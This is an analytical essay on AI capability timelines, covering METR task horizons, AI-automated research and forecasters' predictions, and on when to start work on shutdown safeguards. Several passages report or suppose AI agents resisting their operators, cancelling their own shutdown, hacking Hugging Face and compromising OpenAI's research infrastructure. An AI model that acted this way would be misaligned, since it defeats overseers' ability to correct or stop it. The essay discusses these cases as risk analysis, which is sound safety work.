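METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take to do a large set of software tasks. It then estimates the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025) put the doubling time of this length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

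Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. Four more doublings would bring that to 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. That would take until mid-2028 at seven months per doubling, or until mid-2027 at four months.

The task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the task lengths would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that error would move the dates by about five months.

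A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who extrapolates from when systems were passing through that range will overestimate how fast later progress comes.

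The length of the tasks a system can complete is better evidence of whether it could successfully resist its operator than of whether it would try. The International AI Safety Report says that a loss of control would probably require carrying out long plans despite obstacles, and in February 2026 it reported that agents couldn't yet work on their own for long enough. But a system that can work for a month may have no wish to resist, and a system that does resist might need only a minute to delete the entry that would stop it.

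### AI's share of research work

AI systems that do AI research could bring all these dates forward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. Before June, the agents had worked less than the staff. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

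Performance varies widely around these averages. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). From roughly February to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

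Poor judgement in AI systems could slow the automation of research considerably, but it gives an operator less protection. An agent can cancel its own shutdown without being able to choose a good research question. It would need judgement to tell whether it will get away with this, but an agent without that judgement may try too early.

Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, someone who expected dangerous foresight in 2034, assuming the old pace, would have to move that date to about 2030.

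### Targets and forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LeCun warned in a January newspaper interview that the industry is heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's summary, *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). In July he told a conference in Paris that machines can't yet do what a cat can, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports. This remark, like his others about the physical world, is a better reason to expect a long wait for a household robot that can outwit its owner than for an agent on a server that can.

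OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. This is a company's target rather than an independent forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident. But in 2025 it also set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it met that goal. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

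The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its published estimates every few months. Its main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. The three methods it tried, based on task length, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding, gave similar dates.

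The group's simplest model assumes that the extra speed AI gives to coders grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that coders now work at twice their unaided speed, which is an extra speed of 1. He thinks an automated coder would correspond to 20 times, an extra speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. The date depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time:

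| Present speed with AI | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo uses five months. The 3.6 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. It comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

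These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary slowdown would make the dates later. They also concern coding ability and don't predict what goals the automated coder would have. One of the forecasters, Brendan, suggested that poor alignment could hold back the automated coder, because companies get less use out of a system that doesn't do what they intend. He also thought the group's model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

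Expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, according to the International AI Safety Report. Some experts find it implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the harm could be. The report traces the disagreement to different expectations about what systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Two experts could therefore agree about foresight and still give very different dates for when the danger becomes pressing.

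Forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 could already complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, up from about 5 hours for the previous model, though the uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

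Greenblatt had the opposite experience in 2025, when systems did not reach eight-hour tasks by August, though he had seen reasonably good arguments that they might. AI Futures also found that progress since its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had been about 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. These errors are too small to turn a forecast of 2028 into one of 2050, but large enough that nobody should plan around a particular year.

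AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Cotra's range is wide for a similar reason, since the best systems could already do almost all of METR's earlier tasks.

### How earlier statements about timing have held up

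LeCun thought in 2019 that the debate was premature. He wrote in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an intelligent autonomous system, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He pointed out that AI systems, once trained, carried out their tasks without regard to any objective, so they couldn't spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Some machines could find new strategies for reaching a goal in games and simple simulations, but he knew of no good design for one that could do so in the real world.

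This was a fair description of AI in 2019. It doesn't fit the language-model agents of 2026, which take a goal from their instructions and find ways to reach it that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. LeCun can still say that these agents plan badly and that developers train them in advance. But people use such agents every day, so the debate is now about machines that already exist.

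Russell replied in 2019 that a more capable system with the wrong objective would be a problem, and that we can see this without knowing how the system would achieve its objective. His reply is still a good reason to study the problem early, but he gave no indication of when the problem would arise.

Bengio thought that machines able to foil people's attempts to set their objectives were "not for tomorrow", but that it was not too early to start thinking about them. Seven years later, both judgments look right. Systems resist their operators in tests, and nobody has yet met the conditions of Bengio's own proposal for a safe predictor.

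In the 2010s, before language-model agents existed, Yudkowsky remarked that machine-learning algorithms were nowhere near resisting an off switch. His view that a very rough grasp of the situation might be enough for resistance has held up better than that remark, since many of the agents that resisted in later experiments were still bad at other things.

Yudkowsky expected the danger and LeCun doubted it, but each described the systems of his day accurately, and both descriptions were out of date within about a decade. A statement that today's systems are harmless may also be true but poor evidence of how long they will stay harmless.

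### Whether a distant danger can wait

Zador argued in 2019 that talk of killer robots distracts people from more serious problems. LeCun thought that badly controlled companies and governments were a much more immediate threat to humanity than AI. Researchers have limited time, so if the danger is far away, it might make sense for them to work on something else first.

Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how long the safeguards take to develop. If they take 5 years and the danger is 20 years away, people can wait 15 years before starting, but if they take 10 years and the danger is 5 years away, the work should have started 5 years ago.

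Some safeguards can be put in place quickly. Google DeepMind's researchers used one clear statement about priorities to stop three models from resisting shutdown. After OpenAI discovered on July 20, 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training. It restored the service with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences.

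Other safeguards take a long time to develop. In 2008, Omohundro described a chess robot that resists being unplugged, and in 2026 philosophers were still working on how to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown. Few people worked on the problem for much of that time, so more people might have made faster progress. Even so, OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with its systems' abilities.

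Suppose a safeguard takes four years to develop, so that work started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2030. Under the estimate's invented numbers, the chance that a system with all three conditions exists by then is 5.5%, or 2% for someone who is certain that LeCun is right. Starting now is worth it if the harm the safeguard would prevent is more than 50 times the extra cost of starting early at 2%, or about 18 times at 5.5%. A person who agrees with LeCun about language models could therefore still support an early start if the possible harm is large enough.

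Even so, there is a good argument for waiting, because researchers who start early may protect against the wrong kind of machine. For example, the proof that Q-learning ignores interruptions has limited use for language-model agents, which developers often train with other methods. Researchers can also test a safeguard much better once the system it is meant for exists. These are reasons to delay work that depends on the details of a future system, but they are weaker reasons to delay work on problems that any capable agent would raise, such as how to give it goals that leave the operator in charge.

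Waiting for a clear warning is risky because the warning may come only months before the danger. The International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk unusually ambiguous, but concludes that managing it could require substantial preparation.

A last-minute slowdown may also delay the danger less than people expect. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so the total hardly changed.
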